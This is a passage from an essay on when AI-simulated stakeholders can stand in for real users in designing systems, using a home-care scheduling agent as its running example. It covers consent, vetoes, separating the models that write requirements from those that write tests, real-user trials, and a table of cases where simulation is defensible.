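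Consent is also difficult to apply when the simulated care worker isn't based on a particular person. No individual can give permission on behalf of "a care worker, aged 46", so an elected group or a union would have to decide. That group may not protect everyone equally. For example, if most of the representatives drive, they could reject the longer gaps between visits that care workers who take the bus need.

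A veto can also delay a project for months. An appeal causes less delay and helps people who never heard about the project, such as the client with dementia and her family, but only after something has gone wrong. These rights protect stakeholders' power most directly, so a team whose system affects people's work or health should probably accept the delay.

### Separate the models, then test with real users

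In the course that Lojo and colleagues studied, the same AI system played the client, wrote the transcripts for the comparison group and did the automatic grading. Students seemed frustrated by the grading, and the researchers did not use the scores to judge their method. A company with the same arrangement could end up both defining and approving a product based on one model's idea of a client.

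Using different models to write requirements, play users and write tests is easy, but the models will share many errors. Giving them different information probably helps more. For example, the model writing tests could work from real complaints without seeing the simulated requirements.

The team should also keep some real answers away from whoever tunes the simulation. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that used one set of scenarios to find the best prompts and another to measure their accuracy. Given the variation that Cummins found, a team that tries dozens of set-ups and keeps the best match may have picked one that fits those particular answers by luck.

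The team has to let real users try the system to catch what all the models miss. The home-care company could run its agent on a few rounds for two weeks, with a dispatcher who can override it, and report lateness separately for drivers and bus users. A trial also reveals tacit knowledge, much as the UTOPIA mock-ups did.

A trial takes time and exposes some people to an unfinished system. Participants also have little power if the launch date is already fixed, so the company should decide beforehand which results would stop the release. If an early trial would be too dangerous, as with patients in a suicidal crisis, the team would have to start with simulated users and have clinicians review the conversations.

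### Where simulation is defensible

How far a team can rely on simulated stakeholders depends mainly on how much harm a mistake could do and whether the team can reach the people concerned. A company that hasn't budgeted for interviews with its 300 employees still has access to them.

The hardest case is a system that could seriously harm people the team cannot reach. A simulation may reveal a danger the developers overlooked, which is a good reason to use one, but finding no danger is very weak evidence that the system is safe. The table applies this reasoning to typical situations.

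| Access to the people affected | Low stakes: mistakes are cheap and easy to undo | High stakes: mistakes can harm health, income, safety or rights |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, such as a company's own staff | Simulate to draft questions and options, then ask a few people. Example: the wording of a text message | Simulate to rehearse interviews and look for dangers. Real people shape the requirements, test the system and can object. Example: an agent that plans care workers' rounds |
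| Difficult, such as a small or scattered group | Simulate a first draft, label it and check it with a few members of the group or an organisation that represents them | Simulate to work out whom to look for and what to ask. Pay for the search, and hold back features that nobody in the group has checked |
| Possible, but asking or testing could hurt people | Simulate the upsetting parts, and ask volunteers about the rest | Simulate early tests, then involve clinicians and people with past experience, and supervise the first real use. Example: replies to someone in a suicidal crisis |
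| None, so the realistic alternative is asking nobody | Simulation is defensible if the team says openly that it asked no users and makes complaints easy. Example: a small charity choosing the layout of its website | Simulation is defensible for finding problems, but not for approving a release. Narrow the system's task, leave the decision to a person or don't build it |
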